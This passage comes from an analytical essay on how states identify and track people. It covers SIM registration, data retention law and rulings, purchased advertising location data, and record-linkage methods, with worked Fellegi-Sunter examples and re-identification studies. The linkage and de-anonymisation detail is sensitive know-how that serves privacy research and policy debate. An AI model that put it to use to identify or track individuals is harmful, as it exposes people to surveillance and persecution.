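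The first cut-off, for numbers ending in 0, went badly. *Hice el registro y de todas formas mi línea fue suspendida* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes the case of Roberto Cruz, who had resisted handing over his data but registered in the last hours of 15 August. His phone company confirmed the registration, but the next day it sent him a message announcing his suspension, and his signal became intermittent.

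The threat still worked. Customers had linked 68 million lines by late July, according to Notisistema's *Aún faltan 40 millones de líneas telefónicas en ser registradas*, and 107 million by 2 December. The government expects to finish with 115 to 118 million, so more than nine in ten lines are already linked to a named person. That share has risen since June partly because officials no longer count promotional SIMs that people used for a month or two and threw away, which makes the total smaller.

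President Claudia Sheinbaum said that the government holds no database of these customers and that companies must hand over a person's details only when somebody commits a crime with the number (Navarrete Lezama, 2026, *Hay 107 millones de líneas telefónicas vinculadas*). Unlike with the second register, the police have to ask for the data. But a company can answer a request for 20,000 names almost as easily as a request for one, so the protection depends on who approves such requests and on whether blocking a square counts as a crime.

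### Crime, and whose name is on the SIM

Governments usually defend registration as a way to stop extortion, fraud and terrorism. GSMA says there is no empirical evidence that it directly reduces crime. Tony Roberts and the lawyer Ridwan Oloyede, writing for the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), agree and add that there is no evidence it helps detect crime. Neither source is neutral, since GSMA represents phone companies, which bear much of the cost of registration, and Roberts is a critic of state surveillance. The effect is also hard to measure because governments tend to introduce registration when some crime is rising and alongside other measures, so comparing crime before and after shows little. A convincing test would compare similar places that adopted registration at different times and check whether criminals had simply moved to other channels.

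There are good reasons to expect SIM registration to have only a small effect on crime. A detective may well catch a careless thief through a registered phone, but someone planning extortion has an incentive to use a SIM in another person's name, and these are easy to get. Bell notes that a Singapore court jailed a man in 2016 for selling more than 66,000 illegal SIMs to phone shops. Peru requires a fingerprint to register a SIM, yet its interior minister complained to Congress in September 2026 that criminals still bought SIMs anonymously on the informal market (Saldarriaga Valverde, 2026, *Mininter pide regulación a telefonías y bancos por extorsiones*). Biometric Update had earlier described how street vendors there take a buyer's fingerprint and then use it to open as many as 20 more lines.

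Indonesian sellers soon found another way around the new rule. The OECD's *Biometric SIM Card Registration Misuse Causes Consumer Harm in Indonesia* reports that they activated SIMs with their own faces before selling them. The limit of three numbers per company should restrict this, unless sellers recruit relatives and friends. In these cases the check correctly identified the person in front of the camera, but that person then sold the SIM.

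Registering SIMs to named people can add little when the authorities already know where the callers are, as with extortion calls from Mexico's prisons. *¿Cómo operaban las extorsiones desde prisión?* (Rodríguez Catarino, 2026) attributes 56% of the lines that people had reported for extortion to about a dozen prisons. Prisoners who can get a phone past the guards can presumably also get a SIM in a stranger's name. The government responded to the extortion by blocking signals and seizing handsets.

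Registration also cuts off many people who have done nothing wrong. In 2022, Nigeria barred millions from making calls because they had not linked their SIMs to a national ID number, and Roberts and Oloyede point out that some migrant workers and members of ethnic minorities lack the birth certificate needed to get that number. Uganda suspended over 1.4 million SIMs in late 2023, according to Comparitech. In the Philippines, the telecoms regulator warned people about scammers who offered to help them register.

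These failures matter less to a government that wants to watch a crowd than to one that wants to catch extortionists. Most people buy a SIM in an ordinary shop in their own name because they have no reason not to. If 5% of the 20,000 SIMs in the square were registered to a seller or a relative, the police would have 1,000 wrong names and 19,000 right ones. The list would be a poor basis for prosecuting any one person, but the government could use it to warn nearly everyone there or to dismiss the teachers among them. A register could therefore fail at its official purpose and still be effective for controlling the population.

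### From a phone number to an online account

The police could trace Marta's forum post to her only if her internet provider still had the log of who was using which address. A phone number gives them a second route. Many sites verify a new user's phone number by texting her a code to enter, then store the number with her username. The police can ask the site for the number and the phone company for the name, even if the internet provider has deleted its logs. Where SIMs are anonymous, the phone company has no name on record for the number.

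SIM registration is compulsory in China. Customers must have their face scanned to get a new phone number, and must give a real name and phone number to open a social media or chat account, according to Comparitech. China's newer network identity service can hide a user's name from the platform, but not from the state. South Korea adopted a milder rule in 2007 that required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had not significantly reduced illegal posts.

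A SIM registration law can achieve much of the effect of a real-name law for the internet. Companies ask for phone numbers for their own reasons, such as keeping out spam, and registration links each number to a named person. People also tend to keep a number for years, through changes of handset and address, and give it to their bank, employer and messaging apps. The number can then be used to link records across private databases that no government designed to fit together. Roberts and Oloyede call the combination of digital ID, registered SIMs and mobile banking the "unholy trinity" of digital surveillance.

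The link between a number and a name can also become outdated. Phone companies reassign numbers that customers abandon, so an account that Marta opened in 2021 may still list a number that now belongs to a stranger. An officer who asks who holds the number today will get the stranger's name, and can correct the mistake only if the company has kept a record of who held it in 2021.

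## Data retention: keeping records on everyone

SIM registration puts Marta's name on her phone number, but the police can find out where that phone was in March only if the phone company still has the log. Companies have little reason of their own to keep call records once they have billed the customer and settled any dispute, and the EU's 2002 e-Privacy Directive generally requires them to erase or anonymise the data at that point. A data retention law overrides this by making companies keep every customer's metadata, which shows who communicated, when, where and with which device.

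### What a stored past allows

Suppose Marta announces on 1 December that she will run against the mayor, and his officials take an interest in her for the first time. Without stored logs, they can only ask the phone company to report her movements from that day on, and she can guess this and leave her phone at home. If the company has had to keep twelve months of logs, the officials can see where her phone was each night since the previous December, whom she rang after a protest and how long they talked, all from before she had any reason to be careful.

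The officials can also find people through a place or an acquaintance. They can list the phones near a clinic on one afternoon in April, or everyone Marta rang and everyone those people rang. If each person has 50 contacts and none overlap, including the contacts of Marta's contacts adds 2,500 people. In Clarke's terms, the collection is mass surveillance even if officials read only a few people's files.

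The disk space for these records costs almost nothing. If each of 40 million phones produces 100 log entries a day, at 100 bytes each, a year's entries take up about 146 terabytes, which fits on eight large hard disks. Phone companies still complain about the expense, presumably because they must also secure the data and pay staff to answer requests.

The EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive set the pattern for which data to keep. According to Paulic's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, it covered the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the machine that sent it and the location of mobile equipment, for between six months and two years. It did not cover content. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a European Parliament research briefing, tabulates 2020 data on the fields companies held in ten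 countries. Companies in all ten held the date, the duration, the recipient's identifier and the phone's location when the communication began. Those in eight countries held missed calls, and those in six held the location at the end. The table includes Austria and Slovenia, although neither has a general retention law today, so such laws may do more to extend how long companies keep data than to add new kinds of data.

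Internet logs often need to include port numbers as well as IP addresses, because a provider may give many customers the same address at once and tell them apart by port number. A log of addresses alone could leave Marta's forum post with hundreds of possible authors. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that the EU's police and judicial agencies, Europol and Eurojust, want providers to keep both the address and the port number.

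### Twelve years of European rulings

The Court of Justice of the EU annulled the Directive in April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. It held that keeping data on everyone without distinction interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection. Many national laws stayed in force, so the dispute shifted to those laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that governments may not order general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime.

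Governments kept pressing, and in October 2020 the Court began to allow exceptions, in a case named after the French group La Quadrature du Net. It ranked the purposes of retention by importance and the types of data by how much they reveal. With a later addition from 2024, its rules are roughly these:

| Purpose | What a state may make companies keep about every customer |
|---|---|
| National security, during a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable | All traffic and location data |
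| Serious crime | Source IP addresses, for a limited time. Traffic and location data only for selected people, places or periods |
| Any crime | Names and other identity data. Since 2024, also source IP addresses, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

Names get the least protection because the Court regards identity data as fairly harmless, since nobody can reconstruct a person's private life from a list of subscribers. But such a list can identify the people behind location records, as it did for the 20,000 SIMs in the protest example. A government can require companies to keep locations under the national security exception and names under the rule for ordinary crime, so that companies hold both. The main legal barrier to linking them is that police may use retained data only for the purpose for which companies kept it, or for a more important one.

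That barrier has weakened in practice. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, write that national security retention has become permanent in France and Denmark, although the Court arguably meant it as an exception, and that Belgium's "targeted" retention uses geographical criteria that cover nearly the whole country. Berthélémy and Lund work for digital rights groups, but Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who takes a similar view of France, where the public prosecutor has continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994. France's highest courts consider this legitimate. French investigators can apparently also order companies to preserve data first stored for national security, then use it in criminal cases.

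The Court also limited automated analysis. A state may order it for everyone's traffic and location data only for national security and for a limited time. The models must follow criteria fixed in advance rather than learn their own, and a person must review each positive result. These conditions would rule out using a self-learning system to analyze all the retained data, at least in countries that obey the Court.

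The 2024 addition came from a case about HADOPI, a French agency that pursued people who shared copyrighted files. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed going much further. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states order general retention of all traffic and location data if companies kept the categories in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's life. He still found Belgium's law incompatible with EU law, because it required no such separation and let companies decide some of what to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. The EU's data protection authorities had already argued that the reasoning in the HADOPI case could not justify keeping more revealing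 data.

This kind of legal separation serves the same purpose as removing the join key. But one company would still hold all the datasets about the same customers, so a later government could order it to merge them, including the records of past activity it had already collected.

The European Commission wants a new EU-wide law. It planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and perhaps propose legislation by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the assessment's results were still unpublished and that the prospects for legislation had become more uncertain because at least one influential government had reservations. In late November, Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans. According to a late-2025 paper from the Council of the EU, where the governments meet, most of them want a law that stays within the Court's limits,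 while some want to reassess those limits. The 15 governments that answered a 2025 survey also supported EU rules for internet-based communication services, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath. The messaging app Signal, one such service, would have to change its design to store who sent each message, because its sealed sender feature hides this even from the company.

Germany, which has had no working retention rule since 2010, is closer to legislating. Its government's bill would make internet providers keep source IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months. Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October. The Piratenpartei was still calling on parliament to reject the bill on 16 November, in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026). The party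 favours a "quick freeze", in which the police order a company to preserve particular data once they have a suspicion. A freeze covers past data only if the company still has it.

### Russia and Australia

Russia has no comparable court to restrain it. Its 2016 Yarovaya law makes phone companies keep metadata for three years and the content of calls and messages for up to six months. It also requires messaging services to help the security service, the FSB, decrypt users' messages. The FSB has its own connection to the networks, so it can retrieve data without showing the company a court order. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that these rules violated the right to private life, but Russia had by then left the court's system and no longer carries out its judgments.

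Stored content is more useful to such a government than metadata alone, because officials can later search for what people said. Until recently, few agencies could have read much of it. Language models remove most of that limit, so stored conversations become more valuable as the models improve.

Australia is a democracy that still requires general retention. Under a 2015 law, phone and internet companies must keep roughly the same data as the 2006 Directive listed, but not content or browsing history, for two years. Police and intelligence officers can obtain the data with a senior colleague's authorisation, and need a warrant only if they want to identify a journalist's source. Australia has no national bill of rights under which a court could annul the law, as the EU's court annulled the Directive. Governments have changed since 2015 and elections remain free, so retention does not produce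 a dictatorship by itself. But an Australian government that wanted to misuse the records would already have access to two years of everyone's contacts.

Some EU countries require companies to keep data for longer than Australia does. Italy's retention period is in effect six years for cases of organised crime and terrorism, and companies have to keep everybody's call records for that long because they can't know in advance whose will matter to such a case.

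### Does it help to solve crimes?

Governments argue that some crimes, such as fraud and online child abuse, often come to light months later, and that an IP address may be the only lead to someone who committed a crime online. Europol and Eurojust say companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. The European Commission (2025) says 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. That figure is weak evidence of a need for data retention, since electronic evidence could include a seized laptop or a message saved by a victim.

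In a 2020 study for the Commission, police could not give reliable statistics on how often retained data decides a case, although interviews suggested that it had some indirect value. The age of the data they request is better documented. The Commission's 2011 evaluation found that about 70% of the data was three months old or less when police first asked for it, and about 90% was six months old or less. (Police can't request data that companies have already deleted, so this partly reflects what was available.) These figures support keeping records for months more than for years. Old data is probably more useful to an official compiling a file on an opponent than to a detective investigating a burglary.

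*Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), the first statistical study of how retention affects crime, compared 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries introduced retention at different times and some later repealed it, so the study could compare regions that had a law with regions that did not yet have one. Total crime was 8.3% lower two years after a law began and 9.7% lower after three. When countries repealed their laws, crime rose by about 4%. The study found no reliable effect on violent crime.

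The result depends heavily on the method. The conventional estimator showed crime rising slightly after retention began. Maennig and Wilhelm had good reason to reject it, because it can give some effects negative weight when places adopt a policy at different times, and here it did so for nearly half of them. Their preferred method avoids this problem, but its estimate of the three-year effect falls from 9.7% to 5.9% without an adjustment for each region's existing trend.

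Maennig and Wilhelm's margins of error are also probably much too small. They calculated them as if the regions were largely independent, but governments changed the law for whole countries, so there are really about a dozen cases. Most of these countries had changed their laws by 2009, which left mainly Slovakia, Austria and Belgium for comparison.

The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), a press release on the later version of the study, states that the share of crimes solved rose only slightly and that deterrence accounted for most of the fall in crime. The 2023 paper suggests that offenders learn about new policies slowly, from their own dealings with the law. But if the police were catching few extra people, it is hard to see what offenders were learning from. Maennig adds that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

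Opponents say retention has no effect on crime. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who has long campaigned against retention, published an analysis that found no statistically significant effect on crime or on the share of crimes solved in any EU country. EDRi's *Joint civil society response to the Commission's call for evidence*, from 2025, likewise denied any scientifically proven link, though the Hamburg working paper was already public. A modest reduction in theft and fraud seems possible, but the evidence that retention solves many more crimes is weak. If Maennig is right about deterrence, people changed their behaviour because they believed companies were recording them, and the same belief could keep them away from a protest.

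### Buying the past instead

A state may be able to obtain months of a person's movements without a retention law. When Marta opens a free game on her phone, the app may offer its advertising space in an automatic auction. To do this, it sends out the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device, often with the phone's coordinates. Many companies receive this message to decide whether to bid, and some save it. Data brokers buy these records, or collect them through code inside the apps, and sell the resulting location histories.

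These records can be more precise than mast logs, since satellite positioning may place a phone within a few metres. But they exist only for people who use such apps and let them read the phone's location, and an owner can reset or switch off the identifier. The records usually come without a name, although a few places and times are often enough to single out one person. A phone company's complete log tied to a registered SIM is still better for watching nearly everyone, but the purchased data may be good enough to find out who visited a particular mosque or union office.

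In the United States, police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of someone's past locations, under the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Carpenter v. United States*. Federal agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data they buy. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* cites a report by the news site 404 Media that the Department of Homeland Security buys location data derived from phone advertisements. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Gizmodo that the Defense Department also buys such data and that federal law leaves data brokers largely unregulated.

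Congress prohibited bulk collection under US foreign intelligence law in the 2015 USA FREEDOM Act. Jeramie Scott of the privacy group EPIC argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) that government purchases of commercial data now undermine that ban. He cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to use AI to analyse commercial location and browsing data on Americans, and that Anthropic refused to allow it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department's existing policies on AI and autonomous weapons were sufficient. But those policies cover how the department uses AI, and a later administration could rewrite them without asking Congress.

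Attempts to stop the purchases have repeatedly stalled. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require a court order for data that agencies now buy, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Senator Ron Wyden, still supports it, but Gizmodo gave it little chance while his party is in the minority. In April 2026, as Congress considered whether to renew Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, EPIC endorsed two other bills that would also stop the purchases, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Even if agencies could no longer buy the data, brokers could still hold it and sell it to other customers. Wyden's Banning Surveillance Advertising Act addresses the targeted advertising that gives companies a reason to collect it.

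## Record linkage: joining scattered records into one file

A police force could hold Marta's entry in the population register, a year of her phone company's logs and a location history bought from a data broker, and still not know that all three concern the same woman. If the files share a join key, such as her national ID number, the police can join them by lookup. Otherwise, software has to infer the link from other details the files have in common, such as a date of birth or a district, and some of its inferences will be wrong.

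An ordinary server can join two files of 50 million people by ID number in minutes, by indexing one file and looking up each number from the other. Without a shared number, any record in one file might belong with any record in the other, which makes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs. Software usually avoids most of that work by comparing only records that already agree on something, which statisticians call blocking. Comparing only people with the same date of birth would leave about 86 billion pairs, which is manageable, but the software would miss the right record for anyone whose birth date a clerk had mistyped.

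People who link records professionally use a unique identifying number when they can. *Linking health survey data with health insurance data* describes a Belgian project that used the national register number to join its files, and it advises other researchers to use a unique identifier if one exists.

### Identity measured in bits

To infer a link, software needs enough detail to rule out everyone else. That detail is usually measured in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. A person's sex provides about one bit. Identifying one person among the world's 8.3 billion takes log₂(8.3 billion), or about 33 bits, and identifying one among 50 million takes about 25.6.

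A fact that is true of a fraction p of people gives −log₂ p bits of identifying information, so rarer facts give more. The digital rights group EFF illustrated this with two American postcodes, using the world population of 2007. Living in 90210 (Beverly Hills), which had 21,733 residents, gave 18.2 bits, while living in 40203 (Louisville), which had 452, gave 23.8. A birthday without the year adds 8.5 bits, so the Louisville postcode and a birthday together gave 32.3 bits, just short of the 32.6 then needed to pick out one person on Earth.

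The facts used to link records need not seem personal. Web browsers send every site a line of text with their version and operating system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found that this line carried 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, so only about one user in 1,500 shared the same line.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Counting bits like this assumes that the records contain no mistakes. According to a review by Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, the geneticist Howard Newcombe began the modern approach to the problem in 1959 by using odds ratios to decide which records matched. Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* gave the approach a general mathematical form that linkage software still uses.

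Their method assigns two probabilities to each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It falls below 1 because people move and clerks make mistakes. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. When a field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u). When it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing field has a weight of zero. If the fields are independent, the total weight for the pair is the sum of the field weights.

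Suppose Marta lives in a country of 50 million people, and an official wants to find her record in a national file of clinic visits that contains no names. The population register gives him her date of birth, district and sex, and perhaps her first initial.

| Field | m | u | Bits if the records agree | Bits if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1/29,200 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
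| District | 0.90 | 1/2,000 | +10.8 | −3.3 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1/2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| First initial | 0.95 | 1/15 | +3.8 | −4.2 |

The values of u come from counting. Eighty years contain about 29,200 days, and the country has 2,000 districts of 25,000 people each. The district has the lowest m because people move house.

If a clinic record agrees with Marta's date of birth, district and sex, the weights add up to 26.6 bits. Before the official compares anything, the chance that a given record is hers is one in 50 million, so he needs 25.6 bits to reach even odds. The extra bit doubles the odds to two to one, which makes the record about 67% likely to be hers.

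Counting people gives the same answer. On average, 0.43 strangers in the country would share all three details with Marta by chance, and her own record would match on all three about 86% of the time. The probability that a matching record is hers is therefore 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.43), or 67%. If both files also hold a first initial, requiring it to match rules out 14 in 15 of those strangers and raises the probability to about 97%.

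If software did this for the whole population, linking every pair of records that agreed on all four fields, it would link about 41 million people correctly. It would also make about 1.4 million false links and miss some 9 million people whose own records disagree somewhere. If Marta had moved since her clinic visit, for example, agreement on the other three fields would leave the match 9 bits short of even odds, or roughly 600 to one against the two records belonging to the same person.

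Fellegi and Sunter therefore allowed three decisions: link, non-link, and "possible link" for pairs with too little evidence either way. The operator chooses how many false and missed links to tolerate. Fellegi and Sunter proved that ranking pairs by m/u leaves the fewest undecided pairs for any such choice. A person must review each undecided pair, so a state that wants few errors of both kinds has to pay many clerks.

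The method works well even when a few details are wrong. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, gives an example in which the dates of birth and cities in two records count against a match, but the forename, surname and email address count for it. The estimated probability that the records belong to the same person is still 99.9%. A system that required every field to agree would reject the pair. The Statistical Society of Canada points out that counting how many fields agree produces ties, because matches on three strong identifiers score the same as matches on three weak ones.

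Fellegi and Sunter showed how to estimate m and u from the two files without a list of known matches, as long as the files are large and the fields are independent.

Names make linking records much easier. In Fellegi and Sunter's model, agreement on a name counts for more the rarer the name is. Agreement on a surname that one person in 10,000 has adds about 13 bits of evidence. Combined with a matching date of birth and first initial, it makes a match about 99% likely, even without an address. Files with accurate full names and birth dates are therefore fairly easy to join. Linking is harder when people change their names, when officials transliterate them in several ways, or when a file, such as a mast log, never held names.

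A national ID number would be enough to identify Marta's record, even if the official didn't know her address. In the ideal case, according to Splink, m is 1 and u is 0, which makes the weight infinite. Real files contain errors, so suppose one record in a thousand carries a number that belongs to somebody else. The chance that a given stranger's record carries Marta's number is then one in 50 billion. Agreement on the number adds 35.5 bits, ten more than the official needs, so the match is 99.9% likely to be right.

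That error rate may be too low for some files. *Validation of de-identified record linkage to ascertain hospital admissions* cites a study in Indiana that found significant errors in Social Security numbers when linking hospital and death records. But software can still link records despite a mistyped digit by comparing other fields as well.

### When the fields are not independent

The weights can be added only if knowing one field gives no information about another. In an example from EFF, a star sign is worth 3.6 bits and a birthday 8.5, but anyone who knows the birthday already knows the star sign, so the star sign adds nothing. Fields can also overlap partly. Someone who knows only that a person was born in December gains 1.6 bits from learning that she is a Capricorn.

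Age and district are a more damaging pair. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found that a 19-year-old woman in College Station, a university town in Texas, shared her age, sex and postcode with 3,744 others. If Marta were a student in such a place, about ten other women there would share her date of birth. The formula would still give 67% for a record that agreed on date of birth, district and sex, but the true figure would be about 8%.

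Incomplete birth dates cause a similar problem. According to Splink, officials sometimes enter 1 January when they know only the year. Among refugees whom one office registered this way, a matching date of birth provides about 6 bits of evidence instead of 14.8, little more than a matching year. Same-sex twins are even harder to tell apart, because they share a birth date, usually a surname and, for many years, an address.

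Disagreements between fields can also be related. A woman who marries may change her surname and address in the same month. The method counts these as two independent disagreements and may reject the right record. An analyst can correct for this by estimating a weight for the combination of fields, but that takes more data, and someone has to notice the pattern first.

### What researchers managed to re-identify

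From the late 1990s, researchers tested whether they could attach names to records that organisations had released as anonymous. These studies are the best older evidence of how little information it takes to link records.

In 1997, according to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by matching hospital data with a voter list. The hospital data contained no names, but both datasets contained birth dates, sexes and postcodes. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) reports that the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost twenty dollars and came on two diskettes. It held 54,805 voters, far fewer than the 365,000 possible combinations of birth date, sex and postcode.

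Sweeney then used the 1990 census to estimate that full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode would be enough to single out 87% of Americans in the same way. The estimate fell to 53% with town in place of postcode, and to 18% with county.

The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the gap, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it. She counted everyone in an age group in a postcode as unique if there were at least as many possible combinations of birth date and sex as people in the group. If 4,000 people aged 19 to 24 live in one postcode, there are 4,380 possible combinations, so her rule counts all 4,000 as unique. But if birthdays fall at random, many of them will share a combination by chance, and only about 40% will have one to themselves. Golle allowed for such coincidences.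 The invented country above, with 25,000 people in a district, would come out at about 65%, close to his figures.

Even by Golle's lower estimate, most Americans are identifiable, and many of the rest share their details with only a few others. With the county in place of the postcode, only 14.8% of people were unique, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer, which a police officer could check in a morning. Keeping the postcode but making the birth date less precise protected people far more. With only the month and year of birth, 4.2% were unique, and with only the year, 0.2%.

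Location records are hard to anonymise by making them less precise. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) analysed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which located each person by hour and nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people. That share fell as about the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

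Marta's bank card is in her name, so if she pays in four shops over a few weeks, the police can look for a phone that was near all four at the right times. Usually only one phone will match, whether or not its SIM is registered. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study, linking a unique pattern to a person requires outside information of this kind.

The 95% figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. The researchers took the four points from the phone records, so they knew each one was correct and present in them. An official who starts from Marta's card payments would find some made at hours when the phone company logged nothing, and some made by her sister, who had borrowed the card. He could probably make up for these problems with a few more payments.

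Critics also argued that 1.5 million people was too few. The privacy specialist El Emam estimated that in a file of about 20 million people only 1% would be unique on four points. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) responded in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. With two points, 86% of people were unique in a sample of 200,000. From that result, El Emam's method predicted that 30% would be unique in the full million, but the actual figure was about 70%. His method gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person.

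Using a statistical model, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four location points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound, which assumes much less, was 22% for four points and 87% for five. Even if the model is somewhat wrong, an official can probably single out a person by collecting one or two more sightings.

People's tastes can also identify them. In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Picking out one subscriber takes about 19 bits of information. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an algorithm that scored every subscriber against a few things an attacker might know, such as the films somebody had mentioned at work. It gave more weight to obscure films,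 just as record linkage gives more weight to rare surnames. It declared a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best.

The algorithm could single out 99% of subscribers from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the right record from the data, the algorithm usually reported correctly that it was missing. This is valuable because much of the harm from linkage comes from software that always returns a match, even when the right record is absent.

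They compared the data with only a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two apparent matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. They could not confirm either match, though gaps that large are very hard to explain by chance. One subscriber's private ratings allowed guesses about his politics and religion.

All of these results come from files covering far fewer people than live in a large country. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) fitted a model to 476 sets of results to predict how accuracy falls as the population grows. Under their model, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000.

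Some identification methods stay accurate in much larger populations than others. One face recognition system and one program that identifies authors by their writing style performed about equally well among 100 people. The writing-style program's accuracy fell quickly beyond a few hundred to a thousand people, whereas a model that extrapolates accuracy to larger populations predicted that the face system would still correctly identify 62% of people in a gallery of all 7.5 billion. That prediction is rough, because for data of this kind the model was off by about 23 percentage points when extrapolating a thousandfold. The writing-style program also predates the language models that can now link free text.

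Rocher and colleagues also found that the popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth is unreliable. A method that yields 40 bits on average might identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how unevenly the information is spread. People with common names, birthdays and habits are harder to identify than the average suggests. A government that calculated only the average would overestimate how many people it could track.

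### Errors in a chain of databases

A state that wants a full picture of its citizens has to join many files, and each join adds errors. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* measured these errors for the algorithm that links hospital records in England, using children's intensive care records for which the researchers knew the correct matches. The false-match rate was 0.2% and the missed-match rate was 4.1%. Together, these errors caused the children's readmission rate to be understated by 3.8%. The researchers expected more errors in ordinary hospital data, which is less reliable.

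Suppose that a state's software gets 95.7% of joins right each time it adds another file, and that its errors are independent. The chance that all n joins for one person are right is then 0.957ⁿ. If the files instead share an ID number that is wrong in one record in a thousand, the chance is 0.999ⁿ. After ten joins in a country of 50 million, about 18 million people would have at least one wrong join in the first case, and about 500,000 in the second.

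| Files joined | Entirely correct, inferred links | People with a faulty file | Entirely correct, shared number | People with a faulty file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 2.2 million | 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 9.9 million | 99.5% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 64% | 17.8 million | 99.0% | 500,000 |
| 20 | 42% | 29 million | 98.0% | 990,000 |

Most of the errors in the inferred files are gaps, such as a missing clinic visit. But after ten joins, about a million people would have a stranger's record in their file. These wrong records would matter most to a government planning arrests.

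Accuracy also depends on how the files are connected. If the state links the bank to the phone company, the phone company to the transit operator and the transit operator to the clinic, one wrong link can give Marta a stranger's bus journeys and then the same stranger's medical records. At the rates above, the tenth file in such a chain would belong to her only 64% of the time. If each file is instead linked directly to the population register, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, and the tenth is as reliable as the first. A shared number makes this easy because every file already contains the number used in the register. It works only if each person has exactly one number, which is why biometric registers search for duplicates.

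The table somewhat understates how well inference works, because extra files can also supply extra evidence. Once software has linked Marta's bank and phone records, it has more details to compare with the transit data than it had from either alone. Ten files also make 45 pairs, and a link missed in one pair may be found through others. But software may match record A to B and B to C, yet assign A and C to different people, and someone then has to work out which of the three decisions was wrong.

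Errors are also more common in some groups than in others, and the table does not account for this. In the English study, they were more common among Black and Asian patients and among people with missing data. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* describes a Brazilian project that tried to link birth records to a database covering more than half the population. The share linked rose from 39.4% for 2001 to 80.2% for 2015, and people whose records linked tended to be better educated, more urban and more often White. If most errors affect the same people, fewer people have faulty files than the table suggests, but those files contain more errors.

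Linkage errors would make it harder for a government to follow members of a poor or despised minority, and the police would more often go to the wrong door. Compulsory registration is one way to reduce these errors, provided the state can get those people to register.

A state can also turn inferred links into lookups. Once software has matched a clinic record to Marta, the clinic's database can store her ID number next to it, and nobody needs to repeat the inference. Newborns and new customers would receive the number from the start, so the laborious matching would happen only once, for existing records. Wrong guesses would stay in the files with the right ones, and an official who looked up Marta's number years later would see no sign that a particular link was a guess.

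## What capable AI adds: linking people without a shared number

Record linkage software compares fields, and Marta's forum posts have none. They are paragraphs in which she complains about the mayor, mentions night shifts on a children's ward and says the number 12 bus was late. A patient investigator could probably work out who wrote them, but this took too many hours to do for more than a few people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work for a few dollars. That is the best evidence against the claim that a state needs identity infrastructure to track people.

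### From forum posts to a name

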